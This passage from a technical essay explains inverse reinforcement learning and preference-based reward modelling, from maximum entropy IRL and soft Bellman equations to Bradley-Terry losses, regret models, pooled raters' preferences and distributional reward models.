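φ̄ − Σ P(ξ) φ(ξ),

the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. The gradient is zero exactly when the averages match, so maximising entropy and maximising likelihood lead to the same weights. The log-likelihood is also concave, so a search that climbs it can't get stuck on a lower peak.

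Suppose the step penalty stays at 1 and only w, the extra penalty for a flower square, is unknown. With w = 0, the model's expected number of flower squares per walk is 1.73, above the observed 0.3, so the gradient raises the penalty. With w = 2, the expected number is 0.21, below 0.3. The expected and observed numbers match at w ≈ 1.80.

### The algorithm, and how to sum a trillion terms

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, set out the procedure, which comes to six steps:

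1. Average the feature counts of the demonstrations, and start with any θ.
2. Work backwards from the end to find the normaliser for the trajectories that start in each state, and from these the probability of each action.
3. Work forwards from the starting state with those probabilities to find how often the model expects a visit to each state.
4. Multiply the expected visits by the features of each state, and add up the results to get the expected feature counts.
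5. Add to θ a small multiple of the observed counts minus the expected counts.
6. Go back to step 2 unless the difference is close to zero.

Step 2 avoids the trillion-term sum through dynamic programming, which solves each smaller problem once and reuses the answer. Let Z(s) be the total weight, exp(R), of all the ways to continue from state s to the end. It equals 1 at the end itself. If each action leads to one known next state s′, then

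Z(s) = Σₐ exp(R(s, a)) Z(s′),

and the probability of an action is its own term divided by the sum. Trajectories that meet at s share every continuation from there, so the computer works out that part only once. For twenty moves on a grid of 100 squares, this takes about 8,000 terms.

The trajectories need a maximum length. On a large open grid, the number of routes grows almost fourfold with each extra step, while a penalty of 1 point per step divides each route's weight by only 2.7. Without a limit, the sum of the weights would be infinite.

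Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the algorithms published in 2008 and 2010 only approximate the expected visits when transitions involve chance, and say that the original authors confirmed this. Most public implementations copied the approximation. Snoswell and colleagues give an exact version that also accepts demonstrations of different lengths, and they report that it recovers rewards better.

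### A coin that always lands well

There is a deeper problem with chance, which exact computation doesn't solve. If an action can lead to several next states, the probability of a trajectory depends on luck as well as on the person. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by multiplying each trajectory's weight by its transition probabilities:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Consider a choice between a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives +3 or −3 with equal probability. The risky action has an average reward of 0, which is 1 less than the safe one.

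| Trajectory | Chance of this outcome | exp(R) | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, +1 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 21.3% |
| Risky, +3 | 0.5 | 20.09 | 10.04 | 78.5% |
| Risky, −3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

The rule gives the risky action a probability of 79%. It also makes the coin about 400 times as likely to land on +3 as on −3, although the coin is fair. The formula treats the whole trajectory, including the outcome, as chosen, so it makes lucky outcomes more likely just as it makes good actions more likely. The average reward under the model is 2.56, but someone who took the risky action 79% of the time would average 0.21, so the feature counts match only under the model's own distribution over trajectories.

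This also distorts inference. The formula values a gamble at the logarithm of the average of exp(R), which here is 2.31 points instead of 0. Suppose an observer using this formula knows the gamble's stakes but not the safe action's value, and sees people gamble 27% of the time. The observer will conclude that the safe action is worth 3.31 points when it is actually worth 1.

Osa and colleagues call this one of the method's main theoretical drawbacks. Snoswell and colleagues rigorously derive the formula for random transitions, which the 2008 paper did not do. They show that, of all distributions with the observed feature counts, the formula's distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the one given by the transition probabilities alone. The mathematics is correct, but no policy can produce this distribution, because a policy cannot make a fair coin favour +3.

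### Counting only the randomness in the actions

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced the entropy of trajectories with causal entropy. This counts only the randomness in the actions, with each action depending on what the person knew when taking it:

H(π) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The maximum causal entropy policy has the highest causal entropy, H(π), among policies whose average feature counts match those observed in the demonstrations. The environment determines the distribution of outcomes of each action, so only the policy can vary.

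As before, the multipliers on the feature counts become reward weights. For given weights, the problem is to maximise expected return plus entropy. Putting β back, the entropy has weight 1/β. Now work backwards. Suppose V(s′) is the best total obtainable from each next state, and define

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

where the sum runs over next states. In state s, the policy should maximise

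Σₐ π(a | s) [Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a | s)].

Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, makes π(a | s) proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)). Substituting this into the bracket gives the same number for every action, so that number must be V(s):

V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a)),

π(a | s) = exp(β [Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations. They replace the largest Q in the ordinary Bellman equations with a logarithmic term that smoothly approximates it. With n actions, this term exceeds the largest Q by at most (log n)/β. As β grows, the soft values approach Q\* and V\*. When γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it because each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

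In the risky example, Q is 1 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one. At β = 1, the risky action has probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%.

The old formula gives too much weight to lucky outcomes because it takes exponentials before averaging over the next states. The new equations average first. The two methods agree when γ = 1 and each action has only one possible result. The action probabilities along a trajectory then multiply to exp(β [R(ξ) − V(s₀)]), because every V between the start s₀ and the end cancels. This is the softmax rule over trajectories, with exp(β V(s₀)) as its normaliser.

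That is why the flaw caused little trouble in the original application. Ziebart and colleagues modelled taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh, and a driver who chooses to turn left will generally go left. Rawat and Rust put the model's accuracy on held-out trips at nearly 80%. They say a later study of taxis in Shanghai succeeded because road networks are deterministic and the aim was only to match observed routes.

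### Softmax over Q\*

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method uses a formula that looks almost the same:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)).

Q\* is the value of an action if the person chooses perfectly from the next step onwards, while the soft Q allows for later choices that also vary. The two formulas agree for a single decision, as in the risky example, but differ when one decision leads to another.

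Suppose a walker can enter a fenced lane, where there are no more decisions to make, or a lawn, where the walker will later either go straight or take a loop that earns 1 point less. Going straight across the lawn earns the same reward as the lane. With β = 1, a walker on the lawn takes the loop 27% of the time.

| How the walker values the lawn | Value relative to the lane | Probability of choosing the lawn |
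|---|---|---|
| Q\*: the best later choice | 0 | 50% |
| Soft Q: the best later choice, with a bonus for having options | +0.31 | 58% |
| Average result, counting the loops as mistakes | −0.27 | 43% |

The last row, which belongs to neither method, describes a walker who makes mistakes and plans for them. The soft Q instead adds value for the possibility of taking the loop. That makes sense if the walker might have a good reason to take the loop when the time comes, but not if the loop is a mistake. Softmax over Q\* fits a walker who makes mistakes but never expects to make them.

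Rawat and Rust call the soft version "internally consistent", which is true if the variation comes from real but unobserved rewards. They also criticise softmax over Q\* for "label bias", meaning that paths with fewer branches get higher probabilities even when total rewards are equal, because the rule normalises at each decision separately. This looks less like a fault in the example where hedges divided route B into ten near-identical paths. If the paths separate only after the walker has set off along B, softmax over Q\* still gives A a probability of 0.87 when w = 0. The soft equations give it 0.42, as the softmax rule over whole trajectories did, because each of the ten paths adds to the value of choosing B. Normalising at each decision gives the better answer here, but it would give the worse one if the ten branches were really different walks.

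### Dynamic discrete choice: the observer's ignorance

Economists had the soft Bellman equations more than twenty years before Ziebart. In 1987, John Rust published a model of when to replace bus engines in which nobody acts at random. In each period, the person sees the state s and a reward ε(a) for each action, then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The observer sees the state and the action but not ε(a). For example, a manager might replace an engine early because a mechanic is idle that week, which the observer can't see.

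This is McFadden's random utility model with foresight added. The person knows that new hidden rewards will arrive in later periods, but not what they will be. If they are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and scale 1/β, the expected value of the best option is

E[maxₐ (Q(s, a) + ε(a))] = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q(s, a)),

which is the formula for V(s) above. The rest of the soft Bellman equations follow. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *Gradients can train reward models*, write out the equations of both fields, and they are identical line by line.

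The entropy bonus can now be interpreted as the average hidden reward that the person collects by choosing well. Rawat and Rust show that the expected hidden reward of an action, given that the person chose it, is −(1/β) log π(a | s), so rarely chosen actions come with large hidden rewards when they are chosen. In the risky example at β = 1, people who take the safe action get 1 point plus an average hidden reward of 0.31. Those who take the risky action get 0 points on average plus an average hidden reward of 1.31, so both groups average 1.31 in total. If the variation in choices were error, the second group would average one point less than the first.

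The two accounts fit the same data equally well and give the same estimate of R, but R means different things in them. If the variation is error, R is everything the person cares about in the situation, whereas in Rust's model it is only the part that the observed state can explain.

An assistant that acts on R would always take the safe action. This raises the person's average reward from 0.73 to 1 if they were making mistakes, but lowers it from 1.31 to 1 if they had hidden reasons. Whether the assistant helps or harms therefore depends on which explanation is correct, and the estimation did not test this.

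Rust, who built the economic model, and his coauthor Rawat do not see why people would value the entropy of their own behaviour for its own sake. They point to Matějka and McKay (2015) for another possible source of the formula. In that model, learning about the options is costly, and entropy measures the cost. The person's best strategy leads to softmax choice probabilities. This result covers only a single decision, and extending it to a sequence would require a model of how the person's beliefs change along the way.

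Rust's model also makes the unrealistic assumption that hidden rewards are independent from one period to the next, given the observed state. A walker who takes shady route C because of a heatwave will probably want shade tomorrow too, but the model treats tomorrow's hidden rewards as unrelated to today's. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists make this assumption largely to keep the computation manageable. Some methods allow hidden rewards to persist, but they are still slow.

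### Avoiding the inner loop

Both fields also share a computational difficulty, because the algorithm has to solve the decision problem again every time it changes θ. Economists usually solve the soft Bellman equations with Newton's method, in which the computation per iteration grows with the cube of the number of states.

Economists found a way round this in 1993. Hotz and Miller observed that softmax choice probabilities already reveal differences in value:

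log π(a | s) − log π(a′ | s) = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)].

A researcher can estimate the probabilities on the left by counting how often people take each action in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the researcher can use those frequencies to calculate the total discounted features a person can expect after each action, and needs to do so only once. Fitting the weights is then an ordinary softmax estimation with these totals as inputs. However, errors in the frequencies carry over into the weights, and in a large problem most states have few visits or none.

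Machine-learning researchers attacked the normaliser by sampling. In 2016 Finn, Levine and Abbeel proposed guided cost learning, which represents the reward with a neural network and estimates the normaliser from M sampled trajectories:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σ exp(R(ξⱼ)) / q(ξⱼ),

where q(ξⱼ) is the probability with which the sampler draws trajectory ξⱼ. Dividing by q corrects for trajectories that the sampler draws too often. The estimate is right on average for any sampler that can reach every trajectory, but a poor sampler makes it very unreliable. In the park with w = 0, take the weights relative to A, so that the true normaliser is 1.154. A sampler that draws A only 1% of the time will miss it completely in 37% of batches of 100, and in those batches the estimate is about 0.155. Guided cost learning therefore keeps improving the sampler, running a few rounds of reinforcement learning on the current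 reward before each update.

Adversarial methods do without the normaliser. In generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016), one network learns to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner trains until that network can no longer tell them apart. This method needs no model of the transitions, but the network's output depends on the environment it was trained in. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) split the output into a reward and a second term meant to absorb the effects of the environment. They tested both methods on a simulated four-legged ant by disabling two of its legs after training. The policy from the older method failed completely, but the reward from the newer one could still be used to train the ant to crawl. Their guarantee holds only when transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone. Kang and colleagues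 consider the adversarial approach better suited to copying behaviour than to inferring rewards.

Recent estimators combine Hotz and Miller's idea with function approximation. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) estimate the expected future features directly from observed transitions, using temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the estimate for the next state. The researcher therefore needs no model of how states change. They then correct for errors in these estimates. They concede that the older methods make better use of the data when the researcher knows the right form for the transition probabilities.

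Kang and colleagues drop the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of known features. They train a neural network for Q both to make the observed choices probable and to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. Error in the Bellman equation is hard to measure from data when the next state is random. Suppose an action leads to states worth +3 or −3 with equal odds, so that its value is 0. Even if the network has all of these values right, comparing 0 with each observed outcome gives an average squared error of 9. Training to reduce that error would push the estimated values of the two next states together. A second network therefore estimates the average value of the next state, so the method can subtract the part of the error due to chance. The reward is then Q minus the discounted average value of the next state.

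The method converges to the right answer if the networks can represent it and the researcher already knows the reward of one action in every state. The researcher can't infer that reward from behaviour alone, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. The method also covers only states that the demonstrator reaches. According to the abstract, it consistently outperforms competing methods, but according to the introduction, it outperforms or matches them. All the experiments are simulations based on Rust's bus-engine problem and a version of it with many more state variables.

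A 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray removes the inner loop by rewriting the Bellman equation in a dual form. Rawat and Rust cite speedups of up to a factor of a thousand, with neural networks allowed for the reward. They also warn that estimators that learn from observed transitions without modelling them assume people have correct beliefs about what will happen. If a walker avoids route B because they mistakenly believe it floods, the estimator will infer a dislike of B. Predicting behaviour after the environment changes also still requires a model of the transitions.

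*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) took a different approach to scale by keeping the planning and reducing the computation it requires. It reports hundreds of millions of states and demonstration trajectories, and confirms the 16 to 24% improvement that Rawat and Rust report. A navigation service needs better routes, but better routes are stronger evidence of imitation than of learned preferences, because different reward weights can lead to the same route.

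To reach this size, the researchers compressed the road graph, divided the work by region and started calculating the normaliser from a better initial guess. A planner that finds the single best route is fast, while a stochastic policy, which spreads probability over many routes, is more robust but takes more computation. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, uses the stochastic policy for the decisions just ahead and the faster planner for the rest of the journey. Engineers can adjust the horizon at which it switches to control how much computation goes into modelling the driver's next few turns as uncertain.

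## Pairwise comparisons: what people compare, and whose answers are pooled

A demonstration is a choice from everything the person could have done, so its normaliser takes a lot of computation. When a researcher instead asks someone which of two trajectories is better, the normaliser has only two terms, because the choice set has only two members. The person also doesn't need to be able to do the task. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell which of two attempts came closer.

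For two options, the softmax rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied it to segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory, and trained neural networks on the answers. Write R(ξ) for the sum of the rewards in segment ξ. The probability that a person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ is then

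P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)])).

The last expression is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward. At β = 1, a difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues set β to 1, since the scale of a learned reward is arbitrary. They also leave out discounting, so they in effect assume that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

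The network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all the comparisons:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) + μ₂ log P(ξ₂ ≻ ξ₁)].

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the person preferred ξ₁, and the other way round if they preferred ξ₂. If the person called the segments equally good, both are one half. Christiano and colleagues drop pairs that the person could not compare. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the answers. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference in reward is β(P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) − μ₁), so an answer to which the model had given a 10% chance changes the reward nine times as much as one to which it had given 90%. A tie pushes the two sums of reward towards being equal.

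"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted probability becomes 0.9P + 0.05, where P is the probability under the plain formula. Under the plain formula, a person would pick a segment that is 10 points worse about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people click the wrong button more often than that, however obvious the answer. One such mistake adds 10 to the loss under the plain formula but at most 3 under the adjusted one, so mistakes distort the learned reward much less with the adjusted formula.

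The clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair. The tasks were Atari games and simulated robot control, and between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time was enough to learn most of them.

The same loss trains reward models for language models. The options are now two responses, x and y, to the same prompt. The network gives each response a single score, and the probability that a rater prefers x is the logistic function of r(x) − r(y). The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization change this second stage but keep the same statistical model of a single reward, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Researchers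 who learn from trajectories have also kept this model. For example, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the 2017 likelihood and loss unchanged.

All this work makes two doubtful assumptions: that people compare the total reward in each option they are shown, and that the same reward function explains everyone's answers.

### Sums of rewards, or the quality of the decisions

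Suppose a walker is 10 steps from a goal and receives a reward of −1 for every step. One clip shows the walker taking three steps towards the goal, and another shows three steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but almost anyone would prefer the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. The regret of a segment is how much the person in it lost by not behaving optimally. If actions have certain results, it is

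regret(ξ) = V\*(start) − [R(ξ) + V\*(end)],

the best return available at the start minus what the segment earned and what is still available at its end. The walker starts at V\* = −10. After three steps towards the goal, V\* is −7, so the regret is −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0. After three steps away V\* is −13, and the regret is 6. Regret replaces reward in the logistic function, with the sign reversed because less of it is better:

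P(ξ₁ ≻ ξ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [regret(ξ₂) − regret(ξ₁)])).

At β = 1, this gives the first clip a 99.8% chance of winning.

When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps, which depends on the decisions and not on how they turned out. Suppose someone compares a clip in which the player wins the earlier gamble, which pays +3 or −3 with equal odds, with a clip in which the player takes a safe action worth 1. The summed-reward model predicts that they will prefer the winning gamble 88% of the time. The gamble has a regret of 1 whether it wins or loses, so the regret model predicts that they will prefer the safe action 73% of the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which way they choose.

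The two models make the same predictions when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. The choice of model therefore makes no difference for complete walks across the park, but it makes a large difference for the short clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people, which start and stop partway through a task.

### What people did with a delivery van

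To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues built a small delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road or $2 on brick, while coins added a dollar and roadblocks subtracted one. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these amounts, played the game, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

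People's answers depended on the states at the start and end of a segment as well as the money in between. Among pairs whose sums differed by exactly $1, and separately among those whose sums differed by $2, answers correlated with how much the van's prospects had improved during the segment (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). This correlation would not appear if people compared only summed reward.

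Knox and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted answers that it had not been fitted to, after adjusting the scale of each. The average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Regret is clearly better, but neither model predicts well. A loss of 0.57 means that the model gave a typical answer a probability of about 57%, against 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin. (Ties hold all the models back, because no model can score better than 0.69 on one.)

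When the researchers learned reward functions from the answers, the regret model did better than the summed-reward model mainly when there was little data. With about 18 to 90 answers, it led more often to a near-optimal driving policy. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model was usually slightly ahead. The setup favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers solely to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced policies worse than driving at random.

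The study is good evidence that people consider more than the sum of rewards, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret. Regret requires V\*, so the model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. These participants knew the exact payoffs and had practised the game. A novice watching a chess master sacrifice a queen would probably think it a terrible move, and a reward learned from the novice's answers under the regret model would then wrongly penalise winning. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and deliberately made optimal routes hard to spot, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

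Regret is also harder to compute. V\* depends on the reward, so each change to the reward means solving the task again, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues avoid this by calculating in advance the total features that each policy in a fixed collection would accumulate. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each policy's value is the same weighted sum of its totals, and the highest value in the collection approximates V\*.

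### What each kind of answer could reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask what an observer could learn from unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length. They call a preference model identifiable if such data always determine which policies are optimal, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the reward itself.

If people compare segments by regret, their answers are enough to identify the best actions in every state, even if they answer without any noise. A segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise, so the segments people rank highest are exactly those made of optimal actions. Together, these segments include the best actions in every state.

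One way comparisons of summed reward can fail is that they may not reveal which action is better on average. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either earns 11 or loses 10, with equal odds. The risky action is better on average, but if the prize were 9 instead of 11, the safe action would be better. Someone who compares sums without error gives the same answers in both cases, preferring winning to safety and safety to losing. Noisy answers could in principle distinguish the cases, because mistakes are rarer when the difference in reward is larger. But at β = 1, the person would mistakenly prefer safety to winning only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9, and nobody is going to collect that many answers about one pair.

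A second failure matters more in practice. Adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the totals of two equal-length segments by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which segment the model predicts people will prefer. In the walking example, rewards of +1 and −1 per step predict the same answers, but under +1 the best plan is never to arrive. Knox and colleagues report that summed reward performed catastrophically in tasks that end at a goal unless they patched this problem. They suggest that the problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make every task last a fixed time.

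The last failure occurs when segments are a single step long. The discount factor then has no effect on the sum, so it can't be inferred from the answers. Preference data for language models usually consist of such segments, because each response is treated as one action.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, what have researchers been learning all these years with the standard loss? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, start from the fact that both models have the same form. Each adds up some number g(s, a) over the steps of a segment and puts the difference between the two totals into a logistic function. In one model g is the reward. In the other, it is the optimal advantage

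A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the rest. The training procedure is identical, so if people's answers follow regret, it learns an approximation to A\* and the researcher calls it a reward. For the walker 10 steps from the goal, this "reward" is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, when the true reward is −1 for both.

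Mistaking A\* for the reward is surprisingly harmless if A\* has been learned exactly. An agent that treats A\* as its reward can get at most 0 from any state, and it gets 0 only by always taking a best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Learning is even easier, because each action's immediate score already includes its later consequences. Knox and colleagues offer this to explain why the standard method works so well in practice although it describes people poorly. With an exact A\*, planning is also unnecessary, since the agent could choose the highest-scoring action in each state.

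The learned function is never exact, however, and errors can matter a lot when an agent can return to a state it has left. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the network might learn A\* + 1.1 in the walking example. A step towards the goal then scores 1.1 and a step away scores −0.9. Each lap back and forth earns 0.2, so an agent that maximizes the sum of these scores may pace forever and never arrive. An agent that picks the highest-scoring action at each step still walks straight to the goal.

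An advantage is also a poor record of what the person wants, because it depends on the surroundings in which it was learned. Suppose a footbridge opens behind the walker and makes that way shorter. Under the true reward of −1 per step, the bridge is now the better route, but the learned function still gives −2 for each step towards it.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. Developers learn a score for single responses and then optimise each response on its own, which for a conversation of several turns amounts to setting γ to 0. That is a strange way to use a reward, but it would be correct for an advantage, which already includes the effect on later turns. The scores are advantages only if raters judge a response by its effect on the rest of the conversation as well as by how it reads.

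### One reward for many people

So far, each set of answers could have come from one person, but data sets for training chatbots combine the answers of many raters, often without recording who gave which answer. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response X to response Y by 1 unit of utility (the reward as a particular person sees it), 30% prefer Y to X by 3 units, and everyone follows the softmax rule with β = 1.

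| | Share of raters | Utility of X minus utility of Y | Chance of picking X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | +1 | 73% |
| Minority | 30% | −3 | 5% |
| Everyone, on average | 100% | −0.2 | 53% |
| Single fitted reward | | +0.1 | 53% |

On average, people are better off with Y. But the pooled answers favour X by 53% to 47%, so the single reward that reproduces this figure ranks X first.

The cause is that the logistic curve flattens near the top. Tripling a person's preference from 1 unit to 3 raises their chance of picking the preferred response only from 73% to 95%, and no preference can raise it above 100%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a similar case and shows that a 70% majority preferring X by 1 unit outweighs the other 30%, however strongly they prefer Y. If the minority preferred Y by 30 units, the average preference would favour Y by 8.3 units,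 but the fitted reward would still put X slightly ahead.

Aouad and colleagues also describe the bias more generally. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, and the feature differences between the paired responses are normally distributed, the standard fit points in the direction of a weighted average of people's weight vectors. Each person counts in proportion to the average variance of their answers, P(1 − P), so people who are nearly indifferent count for more than people with strong views, whose answers are more predictable.

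This assumes that average utility is the right target and that utilities are comparable between people. The choice data can't establish the second assumption because, as with the careful and careless walkers earlier, choices depend only on the product of β and the utility difference. Members of the minority might prefer Y by only 1 unit but answer more carefully, with β = 3. They would give the same answers, but average utility would now favour X by 0.4 units, and the pooled fit would have ranked the responses correctly. The claim that the pooled fit ignores strong feelings therefore assumes that everyone has the same β.

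### A voting rule nobody chose

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what the standard fit estimates when there are more than two options. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or mood, or what the instructions asked for. In their basic model each person answers without error, and all the variation comes from the hidden context.

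They prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count. The Borda count of an option is its average probability of winning a comparison with the others, and it takes its name from an old voting rule. The proof uses the matching of observed and expected quantities that also appears in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose every pair is equally common and there is a small penalty on large rewards, with strength λ. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each option a,

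Σ p(a, b) = Σ logistic(r(a) − r(b)) + λ r(a),

where both sums run over the options b, and p(a, b) is the observed share of raters who prefer a to b. The left side is a's total of wins. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher reward.

The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on whether a third is included. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. If raters compare only X and Y, X wins 60% of comparisons and comes first. If they also compare Z with each, X still wins 60% on average, but Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 70%. Y now comes first, although no one's opinion of X or Y has changed. Developers therefore influence the ranking when they choose which responses to include, probably without knowing it.

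The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, so X would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The few who need it benefit enormously. Standard training would teach the chatbot not to mention it, even though mentioning it has higher average utility.

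The fit does rank options by average utility in some cases, such as when the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution for every option, as in a simple random utility model. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can solve the problem in general from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. This is easy to see when people answer without error, because a rater who prefers Y by 3 units gives the same answer as one who prefers it only slightly. Noise in the answers doesn't solve the problem in the example with the 70% majority either, because the 53% could equally have come from a population in which everybody prefers X by 0.1 units.

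### Learning the disagreement

Since the average is out of reach, Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect when it might be misleading. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. In one version, the network outputs a mean m(a) and a standard deviation s(a), and the probability of preferring a to b is

Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

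which is the earlier probit formula for a pair of options, with noise that is independent but can differ in size between responses. A categorical version spreads probability over a fixed set of utility values. The spread represents disagreement caused by hidden context, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate.

They tested it on a public data set from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input doesn't include which question the raters were answering. They then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

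| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

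The cautious versions score each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, so a response that some raters might hate gets a low score. The whole improvement comes from this scoring rule, since the new models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did when used in the ordinary way. The best cautious model nearly halved the standard model's rate, but was 2 percentage points less accurate in judging helpfulness. The experiment tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on them.

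The method was good at detecting the mixture. Responses explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two together. A developer could treat a low figure as a warning that raters are answering different questions. The distributions are still learned from comparisons, so their means are no more reliable than a standard reward as estimates of average utility. Being cautious is also a choice about values. Caution is appropriate when a response might give harmful advice, but it would make the Pell Grant even less likely to be mentioned if well-off students strongly disliked hearing about it.

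### Trusting the majority in each pair

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average-utility ranking by assuming that individual utilities are symmetric around the average, so that for every person who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. This assumption holds for the mixed logit model with normally distributed tastes, which economists use widely.

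If people's deviations from the average utility difference are distributed symmetrically around zero, the majority in each pair picks the response with the higher average utility. Let t be the average utility difference between the first response and the second, and let e be a person's deviation from it. The share of people who pick the first response is the average of logistic(t + e) over the population. If t = 0, deviations of e and −e cancel, so the share is one half. The share rises with t, so it is above one half exactly when the first response has the higher average utility.

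Even under symmetry, the standard fit can get the direction of the average weights wrong, because it is fitted to the size of each majority as well as its direction. Suppose responses have two features, and half of the population has weights (2, −1) while the other half has weights (0, 1). The average is (1, 0). If feature differences follow a standard normal distribution, the second group, whose weights are smaller overall, counts for more, and the standard fit points about 13 degrees away from the average.

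The sign estimator chooses the reward that agrees with the most individual answers, ignoring the predicted probabilities. It does this by replacing cross-entropy with the classification loss, which counts errors. If utilities are weighted sums of features and the data meet some conditions, the estimate converges to the direction of the average weights as the data grow. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. The classification loss has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation that becomes sharper as training proceeds.

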